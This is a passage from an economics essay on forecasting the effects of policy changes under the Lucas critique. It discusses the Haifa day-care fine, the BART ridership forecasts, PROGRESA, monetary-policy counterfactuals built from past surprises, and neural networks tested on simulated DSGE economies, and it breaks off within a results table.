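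| Weeks | Late pick-ups per week, six centres with the fine | Late pick-ups per week, four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (no fine yet) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (fine) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 (fine) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 (fine cancelled) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled and stayed at the higher level for the four weeks after the fine ended. This happened in all six centres that introduced the fine, while little changed in the other four. A forecaster who knew how much parents valued an extra half-hour and treated the fine as a higher price would have predicted fewer late pick-ups.

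Gneezy and Rustichini gave an explanation in which parents are selfish and their preferences never change. Suppose that coming late is worth 15 shekels to a parent. Before the fine, the parent thinks that each late pick-up carries a 2 per cent chance of losing the child's place, which would be as bad as losing 1,000 shekels. The expected cost is 20 shekels, so the parent comes on time. The parent then learns from the fine that the manager will charge 10 shekels rather than expel the child, and starts coming late. After the fine ends, the parent still knows that the manager is lenient and now pays nothing for coming late, so the lateness continues.

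In their other explanation, guilt kept parents on time. Parents saw the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. If the guilt was worth 20 shekels and the fine removed it, the figures for the first 16 weeks are the same as before. But the guilt should have come back when the fine ended, so Gneezy and Rustichini had to add a further social norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They admitted that needing three norms to explain three facts was not ideal.

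They couldn't tell from their data which explanation was right. The two explanations would predict different behaviour if a manager promised, without introducing a fine, that no child would ever lose a place. Parents who had come on time out of fear would start coming late, but those who had done so out of guilt would not.

The experiment was small, and later evidence doesn't suggest its result is typical. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Deschamps and Pénin note that the town had consulted parents beforehand and stressed the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last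 resort. The drop fits both explanations, because the town kept the threat of exclusion and also reminded parents why they should feel bad. In an online survey, people asked to imagine a case like Haifa's also said a fine would make them late less often, though such answers are weaker evidence than what parents actually do.

### Changed preferences or changed information

The economist Samuel Bowles has argued for decades that institutions shape preferences. Economists usually assume that a fine adds to whatever other reasons people have for behaving well:

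total deterrent = fine + other reasons.

They treat the second term as fixed. In the guilt version of the Haifa story, the fine raised the first term from 0 to 10 shekels and lowered the second from 20 to 0, so the total fell by half. A fine of 30 shekels would have deterred the parent even without guilt. This may be why the much larger late fees at many American day-care centres seem to work.

Kranton (2021), in *The Devil is in the Details*, a review of Bowles's book *The Moral Economy*, says that the analysis of everyday incentives is open to the same critique Lucas made of macroeconomics. Bowles and Reyes drew on 51 experimental studies in a 2009 working paper and called their result a "preference-based analogue to the Lucas Critique". The published version, under the names Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, describes four ways an incentive can affect people's concern for others. It can reveal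 something about the person who introduced it, suggest what kind of behaviour is appropriate, make people feel controlled, or change the preferences they learn over time.

This is awkward for Lucas's followers, who relied on preferences staying fixed while decision rules changed. But if a fine only reveals something about the manager, as in the explanation based on fear, it changes beliefs and not preferences, as in Lucas's own examples. The last of the four mechanisms is more damaging, because an economist would also need to know how people acquire their preferences, and would have to hope that this process stays fixed.

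Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued the opposite, that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They thought a change in taste was too easy an explanation because it could account for any behaviour. Economists should look instead for changes in prices, incomes, knowledge and skill. For example, someone who listens to a lot of music comes to spend more time on it. Stigler and Becker would say that practice has made the listener better at enjoying music, so each hour yields more of something they always wanted.

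Their rule is useful because it makes economists look for something measurable, and it would have led them to the fear explanation in Haifa. But it can also be too easy to follow, because an economist can describe any change in behaviour as a change in some unobserved belief or skill, and then no evidence could show that tastes had changed. To avoid this, the economist has to measure the belief separately, for instance by asking parents before and during the fine what they think would happen if they were late every day.

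Experiments with payments give Bowles some support, but the effect is far from universal. Gneezy and Rustichini paid people 60 shekels to take part in an experiment with 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra 0.10 shekels for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), students collecting for charity also raised less when they received a small payment than when they were unpaid. But Schneider and colleagues reported in 2023 that paying people to be vaccinated had no negative unintended consequences. IZA World of Labor's review *Incentives for prosocial activities* notes that early studies often found that payments weakened other motives, while newer work finds that in many cases payments succeed and are worth their cost.

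The ordinary model seems most likely to fail when payments are small, which suggests that an economist could sometimes use it safely for large incentives. For a small one, they would need to know how people interpreted it. A trial would show that only for the wording and setting it used, and the fines in Haifa and Asnières had opposite effects.

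## Structural forecasts checked against events: a rail line and a school subsidy

The natural way to check a structural model is to fit it before a policy starts and then compare its forecast with what happens. Economists can seldom do this, but they have done it for a new railway, a school subsidy, a trade agreement and about a hundred company mergers.

### A railway described by fares and minutes

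In 1970 American transport planners mostly used gravity models. They divided a city into zones and assumed that travel between two zones rises with the number of people or jobs in them and falls with travel time, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. Daniel McFadden recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002) that it was very hard to get a relevant answer from such a model about a new rail line. McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, wanted to model the choices of individual travellers instead, and he chose to test this approach on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), which was then under construction around San Francisco.

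His *random-utility model* assumes that each commuter picks the way of getting to work that gives them the most utility. Part of that utility, V, depends on things a researcher can measure, mainly the fare, the commuter's wage and the minutes spent riding, walking and waiting. The rest looks random to the researcher and covers things like a bad knee or a dislike of crowds. If the random parts follow a certain distribution, a commuter chooses option i with probability

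e^V(i) / [e^V(1) + e^V(2) + …],

where the sum includes every option the commuter has.

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) gives the weights that the Berkeley project estimated from 771 workers before BART opened. Ten extra minutes of walking per round trip lower V by 0.69, which halves the odds of choosing that option over any other. A minute of walking counts as much as 2.4 minutes' pay. These weights serve as deep parameters, since a new railway shouldn't change how much people dislike walking. A forecaster can describe BART by its fares and minutes, calculate its V, and add it to the sum.

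A well-known weakness of the formula is that it assumes a new option takes riders from every existing option in proportion. Suppose 60 per cent of commuters drive alone, 25 per cent share a car and 15 per cent take the bus, and the city adds a train exactly as attractive as the bus. The formula predicts that 52 per cent will drive alone, 22 per cent will share a car, 13 per cent will take the bus and 13 per cent will take the train, so public transport's share rises from 15 to 26 per cent. It would predict the same rise if the new option were only a second bus company on the same route, which is absurd.

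McFadden reports that his team forecast BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips, and that it carried 6.2 per cent in 1975. The official forecast had been about 15 per cent. BART had expected 258,500 riders a day in 1975 but got 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016).

Train's paper is less favourable to the model. He applied it to a sample of workers taken after the line opened, first with every option included and then without the option of walking to a BART station.

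| Way of getting to work | Forecast, all options | Actual | Forecast, no walking to BART | Actual, without those who walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, reached by car or bus | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |

With every option included, the model put BART's share at 12.3 per cent, but the actual share in the sample was 6.8 per cent. The famous figures match the last two columns to the decimal for all four kinds of transport. To get them, Train took out the four people in the sample who had walked to BART and deleted that option for everyone else. This spread the model's predicted walkers over the other options, which raised its forecast for reaching BART by car or bus from 4.8 to 6.3 per cent. So the near-perfect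 forecast depended on a correction that nobody could have known to make before the trains ran.

McFadden concedes that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus.

Train looked for the part of the model that had failed. Two models without the proportional-shares property still overpredicted the use of public transport, by 35 and 22 per cent, against 37 per cent for the original. He then tested whether people valued time differently on BART than on the bus, looking at minutes on board, minutes walking, waits between trains and waits when changing. None of the differences was statistically significant. But the constant that stands for everything the researcher hasn't measured about an option did differ. BART's constant couldn't be estimated before the opening, so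 Train had given walking to BART the same one as walking to a bus. Estimates from after the opening showed that it should have been much lower.

Some of the remaining error came from the data. Train took walking times to the bus from a plan of the 1980 network, which included bus lines that had not yet been built, so the times were too short. This probably explains why the model predicted too many bus riders. The error concerns the commuters' circumstances, so the model's version of their decision rule could still be exactly right.

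*Validation of a multi modal transit route choice model*, a later check on a new metro line in Amsterdam, found that forecasts became much worse when the model gave travel time the same weight on every kind of vehicle. This suggests that a minute on a bus and a minute on a train can't always be treated as equal, although Train's tests seemed to allow it. A version of the model that fitted better before the line opened did not clearly forecast better afterwards.

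### A grant that works like a lower wage

Unlike BART, the Mexican government's PROGRESA programme, which began in 1997, had a control group. The programme paid poor rural families if their children attended school at least 85 per cent of the time. The monthly grant rose from 70 pesos in the third year of primary school to 255 pesos for girls and 225 for boys in the last year of junior secondary school. For the evaluation, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to start at once and kept 186 others as controls.

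Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted a model only to families who were not receiving the grant: those in the control villages, and those in the other villages before the programme started. They then used it to forecast the grant's effects. This was difficult because school was free, so the data contained no price differences from which to estimate how families respond to price. They published a later version as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).

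They solved this by using children's wages. Almost every child aged 7 to 11 went to school, but by 15 only 48 per cent of boys and 40 per cent of girls did, and 28 per cent of boys and 16 per cent of girls worked for pay. In the simplest version of the model, a family sends a child to school if schooling is worth more to it than the wage the child could earn. Suppose that wage is 8,000 pesos a year and the government offers a grant of 2,000. School now costs the family 6,000 pesos, so it should behave like an unsubsidised family whose child could earn only 6,000. An economist can find out how such families behave without data on grants. This is an application of Marschak's maxim, since the forecast needs only the wage minus the grant.

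In the full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child will study, work or stay at home, while thinking ahead to later years. Couples can't save or borrow, and each belongs to one of three types that differ in how much they value schooling. Todd and Wolpin estimated this model on landless families and compared its predictions with the trial results for children aged 12 to 15, the ages at which the grant made the most difference.

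| Rise in attendance, percentage points | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: compared with control villages | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| Trial: compared with the same villages a year earlier | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| Trial: the two comparisons combined | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Model: forecast minus actual attendance without the grant | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Model: forecast with the grant minus forecast without it | 10.9 to 11.7 | 10.7 to 12.1 |

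Todd and Wolpin compare the trial with the fourth row, and conclude that the forecast was accurate for girls and less so for boys. The fifth row gives the model's own estimate of the grant's effect, about 11 points for both girls and boys. The rows differ because the model underestimated how many children would go to school without the grant. In the control villages in 1998, for example, 66.5 per cent of girls attended, but the model predicted 61.8 per cent. Its predictions for children who got the grant were almost exactly right, at 74.9 per cent against an actual 74.4 for girls and 77.1 against 76.3 for boys. As with BART, the total was accurate because errors offset each other, since the model put attendance without the grant too low and the grant's effect too high.

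The comparison for boys is less damaging to the model than it looks, because it included only 262 boys in the treated villages and 182 in the control villages. By a simple calculation, the estimate of 3.8 points has a standard error of about 4, so the trial can't rule out an effect of 10 points or of zero. Todd and Wolpin also note that when families with land are included, the measured effects for boys are larger and similar to those for girls, as the model implies. The result for girls is good but similarly imprecise, so it supports the model only moderately.

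The model can also be used to compare the grant schedule tested in the trial with others. It predicts that the actual schedule would add about half a year to the average child's schooling if families could count on it from marriage, at a cost of 26,000 pesos per family. Spending the same amount only on the sixth to ninth years of school would add about a quarter more schooling than that. Giving families 5,000 pesos a year without conditions would add only a fifth as much schooling as the actual schedule, at nine times the cost. No trial has tested these estimates, and they depend on the assumption that a grant affects schooling as a lower wage would.

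That assumption is doubtful. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2012) studied the same programme in *Education Choices in Mexico*, but they also used data on families receiving the grant to estimate their model. This let them estimate separate effects for a peso of grant and a peso of wages. They found that the grant raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in children's wages would. A forecast based on wages alone would therefore underestimate the grant's effect.

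This is hard to reconcile with the results of Todd and Wolpin, whose model, if anything, overestimated the grant's effect. The two models differ in many ways. For instance, Attanasio and his co-authors treat each child's schooling separately, while Todd and Wolpin have parents decide for all their children together and restrict their sample to landless families. Families may also respond to a grant differently than to wages. PROGRESA paid the grant to mothers, who may spend it differently from a son's wages, and the government's attendance requirement may have persuaded some parents that school mattered.

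Todd and Wolpin estimated their model without the data on what treated families in the trial did once the grant began, so that they could test the model on those data. This meant they could not use the data to correct the assumption if it was wrong. Attanasio and colleagues did use the data in estimation, which let them correct the assumption but left them with a weaker test of whether the corrected model would forecast a new policy.

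Todd and Wolpin agree with Attanasio and colleagues that it would be better to move money from primary to secondary pupils. Both teams also considered whether the programme would raise child wages. If many children leave work for school, employers may have to pay the remaining ones more, which increases the earnings a child gives up by attending school. Todd and Wolpin had no estimate of this effect, so they simulated a 25 per cent rise in child wages, which removed 15 per cent of the gain in schooling for girls and 31 per cent for boys. Attanasio and colleagues could measure the effect because the government had randomised whole villages. Child wages rose noticeably, but this reduced the programme's effect only slightly.

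Todd and Wolpin describe an older test of the same kind. In a 1992 study, Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise used data from one firm to forecast how many workers would leave when it offered a temporary bonus for retiring. Their model, in which workers compare the pension they would get now with the one they would get later, forecast the departures better than a fitted equation that did not model this comparison.

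### Trade agreements and mergers

The models that economists used to forecast the effects of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, did much worse. They represented many industries in several countries, with optimising households and firms. Kehoe and Kehoe, in *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*, summarise forecasts by four teams, which expected Mexico to gain between 2 and 5 per cent of GDP, the United States about 0.1 per cent and Canada nothing noticeable.

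Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, later compared the predictions of three of the most prominent models with actual trade. The models had drastically underestimated the growth of trade and missed much of its pattern across industries. He concluded that they needed a mechanism that lets trade grow a lot in goods that countries had hardly traded before.

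A typical model used to forecast NAFTA's effects contains a number for how much American buyers like the Mexican version of each product, which the economist sets so that the model reproduces trade in some base year. If NAFTA makes Mexican goods 10 per cent cheaper and buyers respond strongly, sales of a product might rise by 70 per cent. But if Mexico sold none of it in the base year, the model assumes that American buyers don't want it, and any percentage increase still leaves sales at zero. Mexican firms may have sold none because the old tariff made it not worthwhile to look for American customers. The number is meant to measure buyers' tastes, but it also reflects the old tariff, just as the 70 in Marschak's profit curve reflected the old tax.

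The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Mexico's currency collapsed at the end of 1994, which made its exports cheaper for reasons unconnected with NAFTA, and the models weren't meant to forecast that. A Dallas Fed account of a talk by Kehoe also mentions Spain's entry into the European Union as a success for such models. He took this to mean that the general method is sound and that economists' understanding of international trade is the weak part. But Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, still found shortcomings in the models' forecasts more than a decade after his first evaluation.

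Merger simulations, which competition authorities use to forecast whether a merger would raise prices, have a more mixed record. When a syrup maker raises its price, it loses customers, some of them to a rival brand. If it buys the rival, it keeps the profit on those customers, so a higher price becomes worthwhile. To calculate how much higher, economists use old data to estimate how customers switch between brands, and assume that tastes, production costs and the way firms compete will stay the same after the merger.

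Weinberg and Hosken (2013), in *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations*, checked this for two mergers, one of syrup brands and one of motor-oil brands. Prices rose moderately after one and hardly changed after the other. They simulated the mergers using several descriptions of demand, all estimated from pre-merger data, and only some came close to the actual price changes.

Two mergers are too few to judge merger simulation by. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues examined 101 mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods and found that the simulations usually predicted larger price rises than actually occurred. This might be because merged firms cut their costs, which the standard simulation rules out. It might also be because authorities are more likely to allow a merger when they have reason to think the simulation overstates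 the price rise. The simulations still did better than the simple presumptions based on market shares that authorities also use, so forecasts that are usually too high can still be useful for deciding which mergers to worry about.

### Moving a model to new people and new choices

Of these checks, only the retirement study compared the economic model with a purely statistical one fitted to the same data. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), by Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and their co-authors, makes a broader comparison of that kind. It uses experiments in which people state their *certainty equivalent* for a lottery, the sure sum they consider just as good. For example, someone might value a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars at 40 dollars. The experiments involved many groups of people and different sets of lotteries, and each combination of group and lottery set counts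 as a *domain*.

The researchers compared two economic models, expected utility theory and prospect theory, with *black boxes*. The economic models describe a person's attitude to risk with a few numbers. The black boxes are flexible machine-learning methods that search for any pattern linking a lottery's prizes and probabilities to people's answers. One was a random forest, which predicts by averaging the answers to similar lotteries in its data. The researchers measured each model's *transfer error*, its prediction error in one domain after they had fitted it to another.

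The black boxes predicted better when the researchers fitted and tested the models in the same domain, but the economic models predicted better when tested in a new one. An economist who chose between them by the usual test, holding back some data from the same experiment, would therefore have picked the kind that predicts less well in a new domain.

The random forest shows how this can happen. It averages answers from its training data, so it can never predict a value above the highest one there. If those data cover only lotteries with prizes of up to 100 dollars, it will predict that people value a 90 per cent chance of 1,000 dollars at 100 dollars or less. Prospect theory can be applied to any prize, and its predictions will be reasonable as long as people's attitudes to large and small prizes are similar. This assumption of invariance seems to have been close enough to true in these experiments.

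Andrews and his co-authors also used the errors from many pairs of domains to calculate a range that should contain a model's error in a new domain, with a probability the user chooses. The guarantee holds if the new domain comes from the same source as the old ones, as when another team runs another experiment. It would not hold if a government chose a policy because nobody had tried anything like it.

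## Predicting a new interest-rate rule from past policy surprises

Central banks have changed interest rates hundreds of times, so economists have much more experience of rate changes than of new railways or school subsidies. Some have argued that this experience is enough to predict the effects of monetary policy without estimating deep parameters. One objection is that people who learn of a new rule will expect different future interest rates, whereas a single rate change under the old rule may not affect their expectations much.

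### Steps within a regime

Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, observed that academic economists regarded the old forecasting methods as discredited, and he thought this view went too far. He argued that lasting changes of rule are rare and that a central bank usually decides only its next step under its existing rule. People have seen many such steps and have allowed for them in their plans, so, in his view, a model fitted to past data can forecast the effects of another.

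Some evidence suggests that private behaviour has been stable enough for such predictions. Sims and Zha (2004), in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?*, compared models of the American economy since 1959 and found that the best fit was a model in which only the size of the random shocks changed. Among the models whose equations could also change, the best fit was one in which the Fed's rule was the only equation that changed. However, Lubik and Surico found a break in private behaviour, so the question remains open.

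Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out when a policy step is small enough. In their model, the central bank switches at random between slow money growth of about 3 per cent a year, which lasts 30 years on average, and fast growth of about 13 per cent, which lasts 10. People see the money supply but not the regime, so they have to infer the regime from what the bank does. An increase in money growth then has two effects. The *direct effect* is what would happen if everyone still believed the slow regime was in place, and a linear model fitted to data from that regime captures it. The *expectations-formation effect*, the one that concerned Lucas, arises when people suspect that the regime has changed.

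The table shows what happened to output four years after three interventions that began in the slow regime. The sizes of the interventions are in multiples of a typical monthly policy shock, and the effects are in multiples of how much the direct effect normally varies.

| Extra money growth | Direct effect on output | Expectations-formation effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 of a typical shock, every month for four years | +3.45 | −3.50 |
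| 1/3 of a typical shock, every month for four years | +1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 typical shocks a month for four months, then none | +0.22 | −0.17 |

A forecaster who used the linear model for the first intervention would predict a large boom, but output would be back where it started. The third intervention adds the same total amount of money but makes the forecast only slightly worse at this horizon. People conclude almost at once that the fast regime has arrived, then change their minds again when the shocks stop.

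Leeper and Zha call an intervention *modest* if its direct effects are well within two standard deviations of their normal variation. The test is cautious. When they used two regimes closer to American experience, with money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 per cent, the first intervention still failed, although people's beliefs hardly moved and the linear forecast was accurate. Many steps that the Fed routinely considers pass the test and are still large enough to matter. But the test assumes that people already firmly believe in the current regime, and it can mislead when they don't, as in 1980.

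### When people can foresee a change of rule

The people in Leeper and Zha's model know that the regime may change, unlike the people in the simulations that Lucas and Sargent recommended. In those, an economist estimates the deep parameters and then simulates the economy under each rule as if it would stay in force for ever. Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon objected in the early 1980s that this method is open to Lucas's own criticism. If governments do change their rules, rational people will take that into account, and their behaviour will depend on how likely the various changes are. The method assumes that people forecast everything rationally except the change of rule that the economist wants to study.

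Grossman (1984), in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, explained the difference with a model of students deciding when to study engineering. For example, suppose that a 1,000-dollar rise in this year's cost deters 5,000 students from starting now, while a 1,000-dollar rise in next year's expected cost persuades 3,000 to start early. If the course had always cost 1,000 dollars more, 2,000 fewer students would enrol each year, which is the figure Lucas and Sargent's method gives.

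Suppose the government raises the cost by 1,000 dollars, and students know from experience that half of such a rise usually disappears within a year. They expect next year's cost to be only 500 dollars higher, so enrolment falls by 3,500. An economist with records of past changes in the normal cost could estimate this drop with a simple regression, without learning the 5,000 and the 3,000 separately. Grossman concluded that economists need the deep parameters to work out what would have happened under a different permanent rule, but not to forecast the effects of a kind of change that has happened before.

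The size of the error depends on how long people expect a new rule to last. If 95 per cent of the rise remained in the next year, enrolment would fall by 2,150, close to the 2,000 that Lucas and Sargent's method gives.

Sargent admitted that the method contained an "internal contradiction". He defended it in a 1984 paper, arguing that in a fully consistent model the government's next rule is another event with a known probability, which leaves an adviser with nothing to recommend. In *Evolution and Intelligent Design*, Sargent (2008) recalls that Lucas read the paper and wrote to him, "With friends like you, Chris [Sims] doesn't need enemies." Grossman thought Sargent was too pessimistic, because economists can predict roughly how firms will set prices, yet the firms still have to choose them and may still want advice.

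### Building a new rule out of surprises

Sims's argument applies to the next rate decision but not to a new rule. McKay and Wolf (2023) showed in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* that, under certain conditions, past policy surprises are also enough to predict the effects of a new rule.

Lucas's consumer, who is promised 1,000 dollars a year for ever, shows the idea. With the numbers used earlier, a single payment of 1,000 dollars now would raise yearly spending by 45 dollars. A payment announced now for next year would raise it by 42.75 dollars, one for the year after by 40.61, and so on. These effects add up to 900 dollars, which is the correct effect of the permanent payment. So an economist who had seen enough announcements of single payments could predict the effect of the permanent one without knowing how patient the consumer was.

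McKay and Wolf describe the economy with two sets of linear equations. Leaving out variables that economists can't observe, they are

private behaviour: H₁ × x + H₂ × z + H₃ × e = 0

policy rule: A₁ × x + A₂ × z + v = 0.

Here x is the expected path of variables such as inflation and output, z is the expected path of the interest rate, and e stands for outside shocks such as a jump in oil prices. The policy surprises are in v. In each one, the central bank announces today that it will depart from its rule, now or at a later date. The H's and A's are tables of numbers. The crucial assumption is that the H's stay the same when the A's change. People respond to the interest rates they expect in the same way whether those rates come from a rule or from a departure from one.

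Take an economy in which a rise in costs lasts two years, after which everything returns to normal. All figures are differences from normal, in percentage points for inflation and the interest rate and in per cent for output. Private behaviour follows a simple version of the standard equations:

output this year = output next year − (interest rate this year − inflation next year)

inflation this year = 0.5 × output this year + inflation next year + cost shock.

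The cost shock is 2.5 points in the first year and 2 in the second. Under the old rule, the central bank sets the interest rate at twice the inflation rate. Inflation is then 1.5 points in the first year and 1 in the second, so the interest rate is 3 points and then 2.

The economist doesn't know any of these equations, but has observed the effects of the cost shock and of two kinds of policy surprise:

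- If the bank raises the rate by 1 point in the first year only, inflation that year falls by 0.5 points.
- If the bank announces in the first year that the second year's rate will be 1 point higher, and leaves the first year's rate alone, inflation falls by 1.25 points in the first year and 0.5 in the second.

What would have happened if the bank had set the rate at 3 points for every point of inflation? Let a be the size of the immediate surprise and b the size of the announced one. The new rule holds in both years if

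3 + a = 3 × (1.5 − 0.5a − 1.25b)

2 + b = 3 × (1 − 0.5b).

The second equation gives b = 0.4, and the first then gives a = 0. Inflation is therefore 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 point in the first year and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points in the second. Solving the original equations with the new rule gives the same numbers.

| | Old rule | New rule | A fresh surprise each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate, first year | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
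| Interest rate, second year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Inflation, first year | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Inflation, second year | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The new rule doesn't change the first year's interest rate. Inflation is lower that year only because people expect a higher rate the following year.

The last column shows an older method that Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995. It uses only immediate surprises, applying a new one each year so that the interest rate matches the new rule. In the first year, people still expect the old rule to apply in the second year, so the method's prediction for the first year is wrong.

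McKay and Wolf's result is exact because the equations for private behaviour hold under either rule, and the economist picks the surprises so that the new rule holds in every period. The outcome therefore satisfies all the equations of the economy with the new rule. If only one outcome satisfies them, it must be the outcome the new rule would produce. A suitable set of surprises always exists in theory, because the bank could announce departures from the old rule equal to the gap between the two rules. In the example, these departures would be 1 point in the first year and 0.8 points in the second.

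### Two surprises instead of dozens

In a real economy the effects of a shock last for years, and the exact result requires a different surprise for every future period. Covering ten years quarter by quarter would take 40 different surprises, but McKay and Wolf had only two. The first series, by Christina Romer and David Romer, consists of changes in the Fed's target that its own forecasts don't explain, which mostly moved interest rates for a short time. The second, by Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi, uses jumps in financial markets around Fed announcements and captures more gradual changes.

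With two surprises, the new rule can't hold exactly in every quarter, so McKay and Wolf chose the mix of the two that came closest. They applied this method to a shock that makes investment less productive, and tried five policies. The mix very accurately reproduced a rule that keeps total money spending on track, and reproduced a Taylor rule quite well apart from a few quarters near the start. Keeping output at its sustainable level would have required much bigger rate cuts and led to persistently higher inflation. The best policy for a central bank that cares equally about output and average inflation was close to what the Fed did. The method failed for holding the interest rate constant, because even in the best mix the rate fell too much.

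A forecaster can detect this kind of failure by checking how far the mix of past surprises departs from the new rule. Like the modesty test, this check shows when the data are too limited to answer the question. McKay and Wolf note that their shock was short-lived and that a longer one would have required evidence on more persistent rate changes.

Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters use the same kind of evidence to judge a single decision. Suppose the central bank wants to minimise the square of inflation plus the square of output. In the first year of the example, inflation was 1.5 and output was −4 under the old rule, so the sum was 18.25. A one-point rate cut that year would have raised inflation to 2 and output to −3, reducing the sum to 13, so the decision was not the best one. This test requires weaker assumptions than McKay and Wolf's method because the bank isn't changing its rule.

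### What the method assumes

The assumption that the H's stay fixed rules out some of the cases where Lucas's critique matters most. In his own model of the Phillips curve, a more erratic policy changes how sellers interpret a price rise, even if they expect the same average path of interest rates.

The equations also have to be linear, so that a change of 4 points has exactly four times the effect of a change of 1 point. McKay and Wolf therefore recommend the method for comparing ways of responding to shocks, but not for changes in the inflation target, which seem to have been a large part of what happened after 1979. The 0.5 in the example depends on how often firms change their prices, which isn't fixed either. People also have to believe that the central bank will follow the new rule.

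The method also does not show whether the new rule allows more than one outcome. If it does, as Lubik and Surico think the Fed's rule did in the 1970s, the method finds only one of them.

McKay and Wolf avoid estimating deep parameters, but they still need some relationships to stay the same when the policy rule changes. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) describes McKay and Wolf's equivalence between rules and surprises as "a scope condition rather than a resolution" of the Lucas critique. That seems right, though the condition is weaker than assuming that a complete DSGE model is correct, and many DSGE models satisfy it.

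Other economists still rely on interventions being small. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses a series of surprises to hold the interest rate to a chosen path. The paper acknowledges that if the surprises were large, people would notice the pattern and adjust. It cites Leeper and Zha's argument that people would take a long time to notice modest changes.

### Using a model only for the missing evidence

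In *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) found that nearly all the available surprises, including Gertler and Karadi's, provide evidence mainly about fairly short-lived rate changes. This is a less hopeful view than McKay and Wolf took in 2023. They propose using the data for short-lived changes and a structural model only for persistent or distant ones. The model must first match the data on short-lived changes, but it doesn't need to explain what causes recessions or how the Fed sets rates, so it avoids some of the most doubtful parts of DSGE models.

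They applied this to three questions. The first two were whether the Fed could have made the post-war economy steadier, and what it would have done in the Great Recession if interest rates could have gone well below zero. For both, the surprises alone gave nearly the same answers as the combined method. The answers depended mostly on near-term policy, where the evidence is good.

The third question was what the Fed could have done after inflation took off in the summer of 2021. Forecasts made with data from that time implied that inflation would last, so the effects of distant rate changes mattered a lot. Models with one representative household and models with many different households gave similar answers once both matched the same evidence. Chang and colleagues' tax experiments were different because those policies moved income between households. In both kinds of model, the Fed could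 have reduced inflation immediately by promising higher rates later, with little short-run loss of output.

In models where firms pay less attention to the distant future when they set prices, the same promise had almost no effect. These models fit the evidence on short-lived rate changes about as well. To choose between the two kinds of model, the Fed would have needed to know how firms respond to announcements about interest rates years ahead, and the past surprises contain very little information about that.

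## Neural networks that predict well until the system is changed

The equations Lucas criticised had few enough coefficients that an economist could say roughly what each one measured. A neural network can have billions. Training adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs match a large set of examples, and usually nobody can say what any one of them represents. Like the equations Lucas criticised, these networks can predict poorly when conditions change. Machine-learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which it is later used.

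A network should cope better when its environment changes if it has learned how that environment works, and not only what usually happens next. Researchers use the term *world model* for whatever in a system represents how its environment responds to actions and events. To check whether a network has a good world model, they can train it on an environment whose rules they know.

### Simulated economies

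Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, used eight simulated economies, all DSGE models, the largest with 230 variables. A neural network used the current value of every variable and the upcoming random shocks to predict the next quarter. Xu trained it on 5,000 quarters under one policy, then tested it on new quarters of the same kind, on quarters with shocks five times the usual size, and on quarters after a change in the policy rule.

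Xu measured errors in units of each variable's normal variation, so a forecaster who always predicts the average has an error of about 1 in familiar conditions. In the four main economies, the trained models had errors of about 0.004 to 0.08. The table shows results for the simplest economy after conditions changed. "Wide" training is explained below.

| Model | Extreme shocks | Extreme shocks, wide training | New rule | New rule, wide training |
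|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line equation | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Small neural network | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 3.44 | 1.40 | 2.78 | 0.11 |
| Transformer | 3.82 | 1.50 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Transformer with an extra training goal | 3.31 | 2.00 | 2.39 | 0.28 |

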